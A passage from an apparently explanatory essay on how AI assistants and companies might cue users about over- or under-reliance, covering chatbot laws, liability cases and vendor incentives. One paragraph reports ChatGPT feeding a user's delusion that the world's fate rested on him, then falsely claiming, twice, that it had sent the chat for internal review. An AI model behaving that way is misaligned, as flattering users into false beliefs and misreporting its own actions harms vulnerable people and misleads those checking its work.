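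Both laws use timers, and neither requires a company to consider whether the user is accepting bad advice. They were written with companionship in mind. California's definition depends on whether a chatbot can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so it may cover some general assistants. Both laws exempt certain business uses, such as customer service.

Liability may give companies another reason to care about misplaced reliance. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading answer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. They also note that courts have punished lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. A disclaimer may therefore not protect the company or the person who relied on the answer.

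### Should the assistant itself speak up?

The best argument for letting the assistant give the cue is that it can draw on the conversation. Unlike a generic pop-up, it can name the doubtful claim, explain the doubt and suggest how to check it. If a student has said they want to learn French, the assistant can also ask whether they would like to try the next sentence themselves, without a separate system having to interrupt.

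But an assistant with access to the whole conversation can still make things worse. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025), by a former OpenAI safety researcher, analyses more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and a user named Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. When he realised what had happened and asked to report it, ChatGPT told him that it had sent the conversation for review inside OpenAI, and it repeated the claim when he asked whether that was true. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT had no ability to do this.

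This was an extreme case, and OpenAI has changed its models since, but it shows a weakness in the idea, because the model that gives a bad answer may also wrongly judge that the user has nothing to worry about. Adler also reports that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages to Brooks, so a separate monitor might notice a problem the assistant missed, though it would have its own false alarms.

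The assistant also has no record of any checking that users do outside the chat, so it could wrongly warn a careful user to be more careful. That would be irritating, and it might insult an expert.

If a friendly, conversational style makes false claims more credible, as the Penn State results suggest, a friendly warning about one claim might make the rest of the answer seem more honest than it is. The experiment didn't test this, but Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a first-person warning can still help.

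On balance, the case is stronger for an assistant that questions its own answer than for one that judges whether the user relies on it too much. The assistant has some evidence about how reliable a claim is, and the user can check whether the doubt is justified. It usually has much less evidence about what the user knows, has checked or wants to learn. To find out, it could ask at the start of a task, "Do you want me to do this or help you do it?"

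### Can a company credibly tell people to rely on its AI more?

Some people use AI assistants less well than they could. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which members of the public used advanced language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do. They did worse than the models alone, and no better than people using their ordinary sources of information. Some may have ignored good advice, while others may have left out details the model needed.

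Cues against under-reliance are most likely to reach existing users who keep challenging correct answers, or who use the assistant for only a few of the tasks it does well. Someone who gave up on chatbots may be missing out on more, but a message inside the chatbot won't reach them. An email encouraging them to come back would look like an advertisement and would probably be sent as one.

A user may also have good reasons to do a task by hand, such as enjoying it, wanting to keep the skill or not wanting to share the data. Doing it by hand counts as under-reliance only if the AI would do better at what the user cares about.

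OpenAI says it intends its models to optimise for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. In a Model Spec example, a user on the free plan is considering an upgrade but is short of money, and the assistant should explain that the free plan may be enough. But OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, though people may return out of habit.

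Reflect has similarly mixed purposes, since it lets people limit their use of Claude but also suggests new ways to use it, as Android Authority notes. Begeek's *Reflect, le pari d’Anthropic pour faire de Claude un outil incontournable* (2026) argues that the feature looks practical but has a strategic purpose, because it helps make Claude part of people's daily lives. The suggestions may still be good even if they serve that purpose.

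Like other reassuring cues, such a suggestion would be more believable with evidence that the user can check. An employer that had recorded the AI's errors on the company's own work might be a better source than the vendor, although an employer that wants faster work also has a reason to encourage reliance on the AI.

A company could gain some credibility by being equally specific about where its assistant does poorly. A message such as "I usually get this kind of tax question right, but check the filing deadline" gives people a reason to use part of the answer and doubt the rest. The experiment in which descriptions of an AI's weak spots improved reliance suggests this could work, provided the company measures the assistant's error rates and lets an outsider check them.
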